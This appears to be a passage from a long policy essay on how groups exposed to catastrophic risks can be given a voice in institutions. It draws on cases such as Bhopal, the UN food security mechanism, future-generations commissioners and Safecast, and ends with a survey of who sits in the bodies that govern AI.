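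The HIV precedent is harder to apply where decision-makers do not need the exposed group's cooperation. The Global Fund relies on communities to reach people who avoid government clinics, but the people who would go hungry after a nuclear war have nothing a missile command needs. Their governments might have something to trade, as Indonesia had with its virus samples, but this would help only if those governments were willing to use it on their behalf.

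## Choosing who speaks for an exposed group

When an institution gives an exposed group a place, someone has to be chosen to speak for the group. The choice matters most when the speaker and the group disagree, because then it matters who can remove the speaker.

| Speaker | Who authorises the speaker | Who can remove the speaker | When the method suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | The country's voters, if elections are free | The same voters, judging everything it does at once | Only states may take part, and the government did not help create the risk |
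| An elected delegate | The group's members | The members, at the next election or by recall | The group has a reliable list of members |
| A delegate named by affected persons' organisations | The organisations | The organisations | The group is scattered but already organised |
| An advocacy organisation | Its own board, sometimes after a request from the group | Its board and, indirectly, its donors | Speaking out is dangerous, or the group needs help quickly |
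| Members drawn by lot | Whoever runs the lottery | Usually nobody, but they serve briefly | The group is huge and most of its members don't know they are in it |
| An appointed guardian | A government or parliament | The same body, within limits set by law | The people concerned cannot speak |

Elections give the clearest authorisation but need a list of voters. Norway's Sámi, an Indigenous people, have elected their own parliament since 1989. People join the electoral roll by declaring that they are Sámi and have a family connection to the language. People who might starve after a distant war have no such roll. Existing organisations can name a delegate without a roll, as Indigenous peoples do for their climate seats, but this leaves out people who belong to no organisation.

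A lottery can reach people who have never heard of the danger. The Global Assembly, which met around the 2021 UN climate talks, chose 100 locations by lottery, weighted by population. Local groups recruited candidates in those locations, and a second lottery picked 100 members from among them. But a simple lottery can easily miss a small group. If 100 members were drawn at random from the invented countries P, Q and R, there would be a 46% chance of having nobody from Q and an 83% chance of having nobody from the neighbourhoods around R's plants. The organisers would have to reserve seats for both groups and fill them by lottery from within each group. Members chosen by lottery also don't have to explain their decisions to anyone, so they are better suited to judging a single question than to years of bargaining.

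### Bhopal: victims who could not dismiss their representative

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, over the city. Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* puts the leak at 42 tonnes. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and American lawyers soon arrived to sign up clients.

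India's parliament responded in March 1985 by making the central government the representative of every victim. *Section 3 in The Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing Of Claims) Act* (Indian Kanoon, 1985) gives the government the "exclusive right" to act in their place, inside or outside India. Victims could not opt out or dismiss the government as their representative. They could pay for a lawyer to assist its team, but few could afford one.

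The American court that first heard the claims had given victims more control. According to a judgment on Casemine, a legal database, a committee of three lawyers was to prepare the case for trial or settlement. The government's law firm would choose one and the individual victims' lawyers the other two. But in May 1986 the court sent the case to India, where the government acted alone.

The government sued for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 it settled for $470 million, about 14% of that, without consulting the victims. People often sue for more than they expect to get, so the casualty figures are stronger evidence than this gap that the settlement was bad. The settlement was based on about 3,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries, but officials eventually accepted claims for more than 5,000 deaths and half a million injuries. Interest and a falling rupee enlarged the fund, but it had to cover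 roughly five times as many people.

Victims had meanwhile challenged the act itself. The judges had to consider whether the government could represent them at all, since it held shares in the company and was accused of sharing the blame, according to a case summary published by IELRC, an environmental law research centre. The Supreme Court upheld the act in December 1989. Its reason, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, was that most victims were poor and illiterate. The judges accepted that victims should have had notice of the settlement, but thought a later hearing could make up for the lack of notice. After that hearing, in 1991, the court kept the settlement and told the government to cover any shortfall and insure people who might fall ill later.

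In 2010 the government asked the court for more money from Union Carbide's successor companies. LawStreet's *Bhopal gas tragedy SC dismisses Union government's plea for enhanced compensation* gives the sum as 7,844 crore rupees, or about $1 billion at 2023 exchange rates. Five judges unanimously refused in March 2023. They held that only fraud could undo the settlement and that the government had not alleged any, according to The Wire's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Supreme Court Dismisses Union Govt's Petition Seeking to Reopen*. Survivors' organisations had alleged fraud, and Open University's *Bhopal 2023* quotes Rashida Bee, who leads one of them, accusing the judges of deliberately ignoring the organisations' arguments.

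The government's own conduct also counted against the victims. Dow, which now owns Union Carbide, points out in its *Government of India Curative Petition* that the government had once told the court the settlement was sufficient. The judges also called the government's failure to buy the insurance "gross negligence", The Hitavada reports in *SC dismisses Centre's plea for more funds from UCC's successor firms* (2023).

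Using a single negotiator in 1985 was defensible because Union Carbide could otherwise have settled cheaply with the most desperate families one at a time, and lawyers would have taken a share of the payments. But the victims could still have had some control over the negotiator by choosing some of the lawyers, as in New York, and voting on the terms. A clause reopening the settlement if casualties exceeded the estimate would also have helped, if it were more specific than the one that failed in the Marshall Islands' case.

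### Organisations run by affected people, and their allies

An organisation run by victims would at least have given them a negotiator they could replace. In 2018, political scientists and international lawyers published a collection of studies on how such organisations have fared in international institutions. The editors found that affected people had gained a larger role since about 2000 in fields such as food, health and Indigenous rights. In climate policy and humanitarian aid, governments and agencies promised participation more often than they provided it.

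The studies found some gains. Indigenous groups won safeguards in REDD+, a UN scheme for protecting forests, partly by convincing negotiators that the scheme could not work without Indigenous knowledge of the land. Organisations of working children from poorer countries challenged adult NGOs that wanted to abolish child labour. The children wanted recognition for some kinds of work and a say in the rules. The NGOs may have been right about what was good for children, but an institution that heard only from them could have assumed that the children agreed.

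Recognition did not always bring influence. Indigenous peoples have members on a permanent UN forum, but according to a study of it, governments often disregard the forum and observers overrate its effect. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold a civil society forum alongside their summits, but think tanks close to the governments dominated it, grassroots activists found its language alienating, and the leaders ignored its recommendations. At the World Bank, officials largely decide which groups count as affected by a project. One study suggested giving that task to independent specialists, because otherwise the bank can leave out inconvenient groups.

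The editors worry most about co-optation, in which an institution gains legitimacy by including a group but gives the group little influence. Groups can also lose touch with their members as they hire professionals and learn to write in diplomatic language. The evidence is mainly case studies, often of groups that were already organised enough to attract attention, so it cannot show how often this kind of representation works.

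Large NGOs have the money and expertise that affected people's organisations usually lack. Two contributors to the collection studied what they call "affectedness alliances", in which affected people speak and NGOs support them. They found such alliances around the UN's food committee and in Malen, a chiefdom in southern Sierra Leone where the palm oil company Socfin had leased large areas of farmland.

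People in Malen formed an association, MALOA, to defend their land. FIAN Belgium (2019), which campaigns for the right to food, says communities there asked it for help in 2011. It took up their case abroad, and the researchers concluded that the alliance helped villagers make themselves heard. But the alliance could not keep them safe. FIDH's *Stop land grabbing by SOCFIN in Sierra Leone Stop the criminalisation* reports that in January 2019 gunfire killed two people after a clash with police and soldiers guarding Socfin's property, and that police arrested 15.

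An NGO that acts at a group's request has some authorisation, and it also has some accountability if the group can end the arrangement. Anyone assessing an alliance should ask for evidence of both. They should also find out who controls the money, because a village association is unlikely to dismiss an NGO that pays for its office.

### A deliberate design: the food security mechanism

The UN Committee on World Food Security (CFS), where governments negotiate guidelines on food and farming, reformed in 2009 after a surge in food prices. Civil society organisations won the right to organise their own participation (Duncan and Barling, 2012). Two large NGOs, ActionAid and Oxfam, drew up the rules with a network of food movements. Their plan, CFS's *Propuesta de establecimiento de un mecanismo internacional de la sociedad civil* (2010), gave priority to organisations of the people most affected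 by hunger.

A committee of 40 people would coordinate the mechanism. Small farmers had four places, and ten other constituencies had two each: fishers, herders, landless people, the urban poor, food and farm workers, women, young people, consumers, Indigenous peoples and NGOs. The other 16 places went to sub-regions of the world. FAO's *Civil society readies its voice* later counted 41 places, after the number of sub-regions rose to 17. NGOs, which had done much of the drafting, reserved only two places for themselves.

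The proposal gave small farmers extra places on the grounds that they made up 80% of the world's hungry people. That figure is probably too high, since a UN task force estimated in 2005 that they made up about half. Even at half, a strictly proportional division would have given small farmers 12 of the 24 constituency places and might have left herders with none. The designers instead guaranteed every group a minimum and gave the largest a modest bonus, much like the seats for Q in the invented council. Small farmers can also fill places for women, young people or a region, so their real share may be higher.

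Each constituency and sub-region chooses its own selection method but must publish how it did so. Food Governance's *Focal Points to the Coordination Committe of the Civil Society Mechanism* (2010) reports that half the members were to be women. The proposal suggested that each constituency could name a man and a woman from different regions. Members serve for two years after an initial one-year term. Participants can comment on their coordinators' work, but the proposal's clearest weakness is that it has no procedure for recalling a coordinator.

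The mechanism also tries not to claim more authority than it has. CSIPM (2023), the mechanism's description of itself under its current name, says that participating organisations "represent themselves". If they cannot agree, they may submit separate positions, listing the supporters of each. The coordinating committee must record and report dissent, and may not treat silence as consent, which protects members who have poor internet connections or are working in a second language.

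Only governments vote in the food committee. The mechanism has four of the 14 places on the group that advises the committee's bureau, which ANGOC's *The Task of Reforming the FAQ Comittee on Food Security* (2012) describes as its executive arm. Business associations have one. Yet the mechanism declined to endorse the committee's principles on farm investment in 2014 and its later guidelines on food systems. In Devex's *Civil society rejects UN committee's food systems reform guidelines*, committee official Chris Hegadorn says several strong countries shared many of the business group's positions. The mechanism's four advisers could not outweigh those countries' votes. The refusals suggest that the mechanism had kept its independence, because a co-opted body would probably have endorsed them.

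A body dealing with nuclear winter could ask this mechanism to name delegates for people at risk of famine, since it already connects farmers and the urban poor across the world. But its members joined to work on hunger, so they would first have to agree to take on nuclear policy.

### People who cannot speak

The food mechanism's rules classify an organisation that speaks for children but is not run by them as an NGO. Constituencies that include people who struggle to organise must make sure those people's interests receive attention. These rules make clear who is speaking, but they leave infants dependent on adults who have their own concerns. Older children can speak for themselves, as the working children did.

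People who do not know that they are exposed can be told. A guardian appointed to speak for a region at risk of famine could begin by explaining the danger to residents and helping them organize, then hand over to a delegate they choose. The law creating the post should set a date for the handover, because a guardian who wants to keep the job has a reason to keep finding that residents are not ready.

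Future generations can never take over in this way. People who do not exist cannot authorise a guardian, and by the time they could dismiss one, that guardian will probably be dead. Today's decisions also affect who will be born. Hickey distinguishes delegates, who pass on what people want, from trustees, who judge what would be best for them, and a guardian for future generations can only be a trustee.

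Future people cannot authorise a guardian, so living people have to. They can at least make the post independent, with a fixed term, a duty to publish reasons, and removal only for misconduct. It is easy to guess what future people would want when the danger is extinction or the collapse of farming, but much harder when preventing a small risk would keep poor people poor today. A guardian has no special authority to decide that trade-off.

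Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, appointed by ministers for seven years under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations, but has no veto. Public bodies must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to reach the same goal. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost as well as its environmental effects, so her influence is hard to measure. The same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure because she considered its main duty too general for a court to enforce.

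Hungary's commissioner had more power. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp in 2008 as its ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, join lawsuits and seek to suspend activities that threatened serious environmental damage. He opposed a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards, which was never built. From 2012 a new law merged his office into that of a general ombudsman and gave responsibility for future generations to a deputy with fewer independent powers. Israel's parliament had let a similar office lapse in 2006 after a single term.

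These cases suggest that a guardian strong enough to obstruct a government may not last long. The sample is tiny, and Hungary's government was weakening many independent institutions at the time. Still, a designer who wants a strong guardian should protect the post in a constitution or treaty, where a simple majority cannot remove it.

The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in September 2024, is not legally binding and creates no guardian with recognised standing. In it, governments promise to take future people's interests into account. They also take note of a proposal for a special envoy, but give an envoy no power to investigate or delay a decision. Campaigners can quote the declaration to governments that adopted it, and the General Assembly will review progress at a high-level meeting in its 2028–29 session.

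### Disagreement and elite capture

Members of an exposed group can want different things, as people with HIV did over drug trials in 1994. A representative who reports only the majority view gives decision-makers a false picture of the group.

One test of a representative is to have them write down the strongest minority position in the group and show it to people who hold it. If those people would sign it, the representative is reporting their view fairly. If they would not, or if the representative cannot name anyone who disagrees, the institution should hear from the dissenters directly. If the same people lose in decision after decision, as tenants might to landowners, they need their own seat. If the divisions change from one issue to the next, one seat with recorded dissent is probably enough.

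Elite capture is harder to detect, because the people who benefit from it usually provide the information. At a 2012 conference on land deals in Sierra Leone, a farmer from Pujehun, the district that includes Malen, described losing the land she used for crops, firewood and medicinal herbs. "The Paramount Chief gives all the land away," she said (Oakland Institute, 2012). Her complaint concerned a different palm oil company, but there too an investor could say it had the consent of the community's recognised leader, even though the woman who farmed the land had not agreed.

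To test for capture, an assessor can trace who gained and who lost money, jobs and land from the last few decisions the representative supported. If leaders and their relatives gained while poorer members bore the losses, the representative probably serves an elite, even if elected. The assessor should also interview randomly chosen members without their leaders present, and ask whether they knew about the decisions beforehand and could have objected safely. Leaders sometimes gain from decisions that help everyone, so a chief who receives rent from a lease is not necessarily corrupt. But he did not represent the farmers on that land if they first heard of the lease when the bulldozers arrived.

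## What a group needs in order to act for itself

A delegate whom farmers have properly chosen can still be unable to question the figures in the papers for a meeting on nuclear winter. A group needs six things to use a seat well, and few exposed groups have them all: information it can trust, money, an organisation that lasts, access to law, allies, and something the other side wants.

### Independent information: radiation readings after Fukushima

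When the Fukushima nuclear plant failed in March 2011, people living nearby wanted to know which places were safe. The government and the plant's operator did not give them accurate readings, according to *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima*, a Discover article by the social scientist Michiel Van Oudheusden. Volunteers fixed a homemade Geiger counter to a car and drove around the region. The Japan Times (2018) reports that they found radiation differed sharply from one street to the next, while the government was publishing averages for whole cities. Those averages were little help to parents deciding whether their children could walk to school.

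The volunteers called their project Safecast and put every reading online for anyone to use. They designed a small Geiger counter that people could buy as a kit, so many volunteers paid for their own equipment. By August 2017 they had published more than 75 million readings from an estimated 3,000 people (Brown, Franken and colleagues, *The Safecast Report*, 2017).

Local officials were fairly quick to use the data. Three cities in Fukushima worked with Safecast to survey their roads in 2012 and 2013, and the prefecture used some of Safecast's readings in its own map, as Abe (2014) describes in *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11*. Nuclear specialists were slower; nine years after the accident, Van Oudheusden found that the IAEA had cautiously approached citizen groups, but that many experts still thought the public could not be trusted with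 the science.

The readings were better than those experts assumed. Hultquist and Cervone (2018), in *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, compared them with an aerial survey by the American and Japanese governments. After converting the units and allowing for radioactive decay, they found similar patterns on the ground and statistically significant correlations, which also means the official survey was broadly right. Pieter Franken, one of Safecast's founders, told AFP (*'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima*, 2018) that the volunteers' data mostly agreed with official measurements but covered the homes, schools and workplaces people cared about. He has also claimed, in Yes! Magazine's *Measuring Fukushima's Impact*, that independent data and American aerial monitoring helped to correct badly drawn evacuation zones, though as a founder he is not a neutral source.

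Abe points out that people choose where Safecast measures and how its map is coloured, although Safecast describes its data as apolitical. In Okuma, the town where the plant stands, volunteers had logged 538,439 readings by November 2012, but in several months they logged none. A small core did much of the work, since 12 accounts had each uploaded more than a million readings by 2017. The founders were based in Tokyo, Los Angeles and Boston. A colleague with experience of grant applications helped them win money from an American foundation, but most villages beside a nuclear plant have nobody like that to help them.

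Radiation is also unusually easy to measure once it has escaped. But neighbours cannot use a Geiger counter to find out how likely a reactor is to fail, and no cheap instrument detects poor safety practice in a virus laboratory or an AI company. To judge those risks, a group needs the institution's documents and an expert who can explain them.

### Money: grants to hire an expert

The United States pays for such experts at some of its worst toxic waste sites. Under a 1986 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can give a residents' group a technical assistance grant to hire an adviser it chooses. The adviser reads the agency's studies, explains them in ordinary language and helps residents comment before the agency decides how to clean up the site. The grant is initially up to $50,000, and the EPA can add money if the site is complicated. Only one group at each site can hold a grant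 at a time, and companies that may have caused the pollution cannot apply.

The group must normally contribute a fifth of the project's total cost, or $12,500 alongside a full grant, though volunteers' time can count towards this. It also has to incorporate and keep accounts to federal standards, which is a lot to ask of neighbours who have just learned that their water is contaminated. The group can't spend the grant on lawsuits, health studies or new samples. Residents can therefore use it to hire someone to criticise the agency's data, but not to collect their own data as Safecast did.

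A dam at Milltown, Montana, had trapped millions of tonnes of mining waste, and arsenic from the waste had reached local wells. A residents' committee used technical assistance grants to have specialists review the clean-up plans. The company responsible for the waste wanted to leave the dam in place, but in 2004 the EPA decided to remove it along with the worst of the sediment. The county government and a large public campaign had supported removal, so it is hard to say how much the specialists' work contributed. With their help, residents could at least argue with professionals about sediment and groundwater.

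### Organisation: enough people for every room

International negotiations require more people than most exposed groups can send. At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, the host, registered 2,229 delegates and Brazil registered 1,914. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 1,033 from the ten most climate-vulnerable countries combined. These figures exaggerate the gap in negotiating strength, because large delegations include officials' guests, business people and others who never negotiate. But small delegations are still at a disadvantage when meetings overlap.

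The climate convention's trust fund usually pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country to attend the annual conference, and for three from each of the poorest countries and small island states. Under the convention's guidance, organisers should hold no more than six meetings at once where possible. Three delegates can cover half of those, or fewer if one is ill, resting after a night session or meeting another delegation. A delegate who misses a session may find that the others have agreed on a paragraph and don't want to reopen it. The island states' alliance reduces the problem by dividing subjects among its members, but a member that disagrees with its allies still needs its own delegate in the room.

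Even a full delegation depends on people back home who can analyse a proposal overnight. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a writer who worked at the IAEA reports that officials from developing countries took part in the agency's decisions, though their countries often had few trained specialists in the fields those officials oversaw. Talented graduates had gone to universities in richer countries, and many had no laboratory or career to return to. The writer concludes that representation at the agency had grown faster than scientific capacity at home.

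This is one person's recollection, and it partly confuses IAEA staff with diplomats. IAEA staff must not take instructions from any government, so a Ghanaian director there does not represent Ghana. The point applies better to diplomats. The same writer notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent from a General Assembly vote on a UN AI panel, and interprets this as quiet protest, but understaffed missions would produce the same pattern.

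### Access to law: an association of older women

Organisation can also determine who gets into court. In 2016 older Swiss women formed an association, KlimaSeniorinnen, to argue that their government's weak climate policy endangered them, because heatwaves kill older women at a high rate. They lost in the Swiss courts and went to the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2024 that court ruled by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life.

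Four women had also applied as individuals, but the court rejected their claims because none had shown that she was affected severely enough. It let the association sue on behalf of its more than 2,000 members. To qualify, an association must be lawfully established, exist to defend the people affected and genuinely represent them. An exposed group that wants to sue this way should therefore write its purpose into its statutes and keep a list of members well before it has a case.

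The women needed help from Greenpeace's Swiss branch, which proposed the association and covered its legal costs over eight years. The court ordered Switzerland to repay €80,000 of those costs. After the ruling, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. On the day of the ruling, the same court rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against more than 30 governments. It ruled that it could not hear their claims against foreign governments because the six were not under those governments' jurisdiction. That reasoning would also exclude most people exposed to another country's weapons or laboratories.

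### Allies: survivors of cluster bombs

Allies can bring affected people into meetings they could not enter alone. In 2007 Handicap International, a charity, brought together survivors of cluster bombs from several countries and trained them to campaign for a ban. Afghanistan had not planned to sign the treaty banning the weapons at the Oslo ceremony in December 2008. Soraj Ghulam Habib, a 17-year-old Afghan who had lost both legs to a cluster bomb, urged his country's diplomats to reconsider, and they signed before the conference ended. The treaty requires governments to assist victims, defined to include the people injured and their affected families and communities.

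Habib's appeal was probably not the only reason for the change, since other governments and campaigners were also pressing Afghanistan. But he would not have been in Oslo without an organisation to pay his fare and arrange the meetings. Such help works best when the organisation and the speaker have agreed in advance who decides what the speaker will ask for. Otherwise the organisation can easily choose survivors whose views match its own.

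### Something the other side needs

Indonesia's virus samples got the attention of governments that had ignored its complaints about vaccines. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) look for comparable leverage over AI. They argue that some Global South countries could help prevent a catastrophe caused by highly capable AI, even though the leading developers are based elsewhere. They make four claims, three about how companies build AI and one about diplomacy.

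| Source of influence | What governments could do with it | Support from later events |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and supercomputers | Require reports of large training runs, inspect sites and fine companies that hide runs | Fairly strong for a few countries |
| Human feedback work | Raise wages and taxes, making training more expensive | Weak |
| Fine-tuning of open models | Require risk assessments, monitoring and sometimes approval before release | The models are available, but the influence is unproven |
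| Coalitions in international bodies | Shape new rules and how institutions apply them | Good for agendas, weak for binding rules |

The claim about data centres has held up best. The 2023 paper cited India's supercomputers and plans by Amazon and Microsoft for very large sites there. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, says that India has since deployed more than 38,000 advanced chips through a national programme, and that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has launched an AI company that includes data centres.

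But the host countries still depend on foreign chips. According to the 2023 paper, countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the best ones. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped chip imports by India and most other countries, then withdrew it in May. If a government inspects a foreign company's data centre too aggressively, the country's next shipment of chips may be delayed, or the company may build elsewhere.

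Human feedback gives less leverage. Companies pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2023 much of this work, and of data labelling generally, took place in countries such as Kenya, where one contractor reportedly paid around $13 to $16 a day. The paper proposes raising wages and taxes to make dangerous models more expensive to build. But in March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya, which shows how easily an employer can leave. The paper concedes that rich companies could pay more. Higher costs could also discourage the work that makes models safer. Better wages may be justified for the workers' sake, but they are a poor way to prevent catastrophe.

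Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which takes far less computing power than building one. The third claim depended on companies continuing to release powerful models that anyone can download, and they have. Cai and Guan describe Chinese open models as one of the main ways China's technology reaches the Global South. Developers in any country can use these models, so a strict rule in Nairobi does not stop a developer in another city. Such a rule can keep a government from becoming the weak link, but it gives that government little influence over anyone else.

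Cai and Guan cite earlier coalitions of developing countries, which wrote their different responsibilities into the UN climate convention and made public health a powerful argument against strict drug patents. They show that developing countries have had a similar effect on AI governance through UN resolutions since 2024 that link AI to development and the training of officials. They also find that these countries have the most say in bodies that cannot make binding rules and the least where companies and rich governments set technical standards and control exports.

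The coalitions may also push in a different direction from the one hoped for in the 2023 paper, which warned that countries might come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development and so resist limits on it. Most of the African governments in the Fudan report put development first and distrust expensive safety rules. They have good reasons, but a Global South coalition with these priorities could succeed without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

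### The Global South has very unequal resources

Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI policy. The table gives one or two examples of each type, with each country's rank among 195 governments for AI readiness.

| Type | Example | Readiness rank | Data centres | People online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty-shaping: builds its own capacity and proposes rules | India | 27 | 296 | 65% |
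| Rule-balancing: works through flexible regional agreements | Indonesia | 46 | 198 | 73% |
| Development-first: uses AI mainly for farming, health and schools | Kenya | 68 | 19 | 35% |
| External-embedding: relies on rules written elsewhere | Uruguay | 55 | 10 | 92% |
| External-embedding | Fiji | 108 | Not given | 75% |

The types are less precise than they look. Cai and Guan put Uruguay in the group with the weakest capacity, but it ranks above Kenya, and above Mexico, which they put in the strongest group. Counting data centres also gives a small server hall the same weight as an enormous training site. The report comes from a Chinese state university and is generous about China's own programmes, although the rankings are from British and UN sources.

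The differences among Global South states are still large enough to matter for representation. India has over 15 times as many data centres as Kenya, and its leverage over a company that wants to build there does not help Fiji. Cai and Guan warn that the stronger states speak for the Global South while pursuing their own industries' interests, so they are "not necessarily faithful agents" of the rest. Money and staff do not guarantee competence. In April 2026 South Africa, one of the better-equipped African countries, had to withdraw its draft AI policy after readers found that AI had invented some of the sources cited in it.

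Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends on capability more than on "seats at the table". They are right that an invitation is not enough, but a group with training and no seat is easy to ignore, however well informed it is. Having a seat also often persuades funders to pay for the training. A designer should therefore budget for both seats and training from the start.

### What one seat costs

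Suppose a federation of farmers in a lower-income country wins a seat on an international body dealing with the risk of global famine. The body meets in Geneva for a week four times a year. The figures below are invented but meant to be realistic.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staff | A representative at $45,000 and a coordinator at $30,000, including taxes | $75,000 | 43% |
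| Travel | Two people at four meetings, at $3,500 per person each time | $28,000 | 16% |
| Translation | 300 pages into two languages, at $30 a page | $18,000 | 10% |
| Consultation at home | 20 local meetings at $1,500 each | $30,000 | 17% |
| Technical advice | 40 days at $600 a day | $24,000 | 14% |
| Total | | $175,000 | 100% |

A travel grant for one delegate would provide $14,000, or 8% of the total budget, and grants for both delegates would cover 16%. In a richer country with salaries twice as high, the total would be $250,000 and a grant for one delegate would cover less than 6%. The budget leaves out rent, insurance and an audit.

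A federation with only the travel grant would probably send a volunteer whose only preparation was reading some of the papers on the flight. The volunteer might speak well but could not report what members thought of a proposal they had never seen. Consulting members makes the delegate a representative, though it is tempting to cut because nobody in Geneva would notice its absence. It also takes more than one meeting per district. *Participation of the Most Vulnerable in Disaster Risk Reduction* (Alexander, de Milliano and Bahinipati, 2010) describes research in the Maldives which found that people on the same island disagreed about past disasters and future dangers. It recommends hearing separately from groups that differ by sex, social role and location.

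The institution can reduce some of these costs itself. If it translated its own papers, every group using those languages would benefit. Holding two of the four meetings online would save the federation $14,000, though its delegates would miss the corridor conversations in which governments often settle matters. Sending papers six weeks ahead would cost almost nothing and give the coordinator time to consult.

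### Dependence on funders

A group that relies on one funder has to worry about annoying it. In December 2013 Australia's government announced that it was ending funding for the Environmental Defenders Offices, which gave communities legal help in disputes over projects such as mines. The offices survived on other income until a new government restored federal support in 2022, but a small village association might have closed within months.

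Multi-year grants for general costs are the simplest protection, because the group does not have to please a funder every year to get its grant renewed. The group can also refuse to take more than a third of its income from one source, which is about $58,000 for the farmers' federation. A reserve of half a year's costs, or $87,500 for the federation, would give it time to replace a funder that left. Few poor groups can save that much, so the institution could provide the reserve when it creates the seat.

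A compulsory levy like Sweden's avoids dependence on donors. The money should go to an independent trustee, since a company that pays a group directly will expect something in return. The group should publish its funders' names and any conditions on the funding, so members can judge whether its positions have shifted to suit the funders.

### Retaliation against speakers

Some speakers risk detention or death, not just the loss of a grant. Cao Shunli, a Chinese activist, campaigned for ordinary citizens to take part in writing the human rights report that China had to submit to the UN. In September 2013 the authorities stopped her at Beijing airport on her way to a training course in Geneva and detained her. She became seriously ill in custody and died in March 2014. When activists at the UN Human Rights Council tried to hold a minute's silence for her, China objected and the council sided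 with it.

An institution that invites people to speak should therefore ask them beforehand what reprisals they might face at home. It can accept written or anonymous evidence, let someone living abroad deliver it, and keep travel plans confidential. It should also name an official to contact the government within a day if a speaker disappears or loses a job, and to check on the speaker again several months later, when foreign attention has faded. The UN publishes an annual report on reprisals against people who cooperate with it, which embarrasses some governments but usually comes too late to help the person.

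Anonymity makes representatives harder to hold to account. One solution is to leave the speaker's name out of the institution's public records but let the members who chose the speaker know it, and have a trusted outside organisation confirm the speaker's identity and authority. This works for a small association but not for a federation of thousands, where somebody will eventually reveal the name. For a large group in a dangerous country, it is safer to have several spokespeople, at least one of them abroad, so that the group can still be heard if one is silenced.

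## Artificial intelligence: who is represented in the bodies that govern it

A farmers' federation with a trained delegate and $175,000 a year would still have to find an AI body worth joining. Many bodies now discuss AI, but few can stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous system, and those few are the hardest for outsiders to enter. The table lists the bodies with the most direct control first.

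| Body | What it can decide | Who sits in it | Place for exposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' boards | Whether to train, release or withdraw a system | Directors chosen by shareholders, founders or a linked foundation or trust | None reserved |
| National and EU regulators | Binding rules and penalties in their own territory | Officials | Complaints and consultation, in some places |
| White House accord and US–China dialogue | Voluntary promises and exchanges of information | The US government with six companies, or with China | None |
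| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared methods of testing | Government institutes from ten members | None reserved |
| AI summits | Declarations and voluntary pledges | Governments, companies and others the host invites | Speaking, mostly at side events |
| UN scientific panel | The content of its own reports | 40 experts | None reserved |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | All UN member states, with other groups taking part | Being heard |

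### Company boards and safety frameworks

In most countries a company can release a powerful AI system once its executives and directors agree. At Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, founders hold most of the shareholder votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have arrangements meant to restrain the profit motive. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the directors. The trustees have included the heads of two charities that work on health in poor countries. These trustees probably understand those countries better than most directors do, but trustees pick their own successors, so nobody in those countries appointed them or can remove them.

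Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people "materially affected" by the company's conduct, which sounds like the all-affected principle. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

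Developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a system has them. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied and can change the terms. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. People outside the company have no say in how much danger the framework allows. There is still a reasonable case for leaving much of this work to companies, because the people who built a system can find a fault in it and withdraw it within hours.

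### What governments can require

Governments can bind companies, though only within their jurisdiction. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state has a seat on the board that coordinates enforcement, and companies, academics and civil society groups sit on an advisory forum. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach. However, many of the act's protections are not yet in force. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

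The United States relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release, and expressly rules out licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not say what officials should do during that time other than decide whether a model is covered.

About 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, and about 15% is in China. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. They depend on rules made by the American and Chinese governments, which are not accountable to them, or on whatever their own governments can negotiate.

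### Safety institutes and summits

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems and study how they fail. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network compares testing methods but cannot block a system's release. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, complained that his country was the network's only member from the Global South. He also argued that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", so most rich countries are outsiders too.

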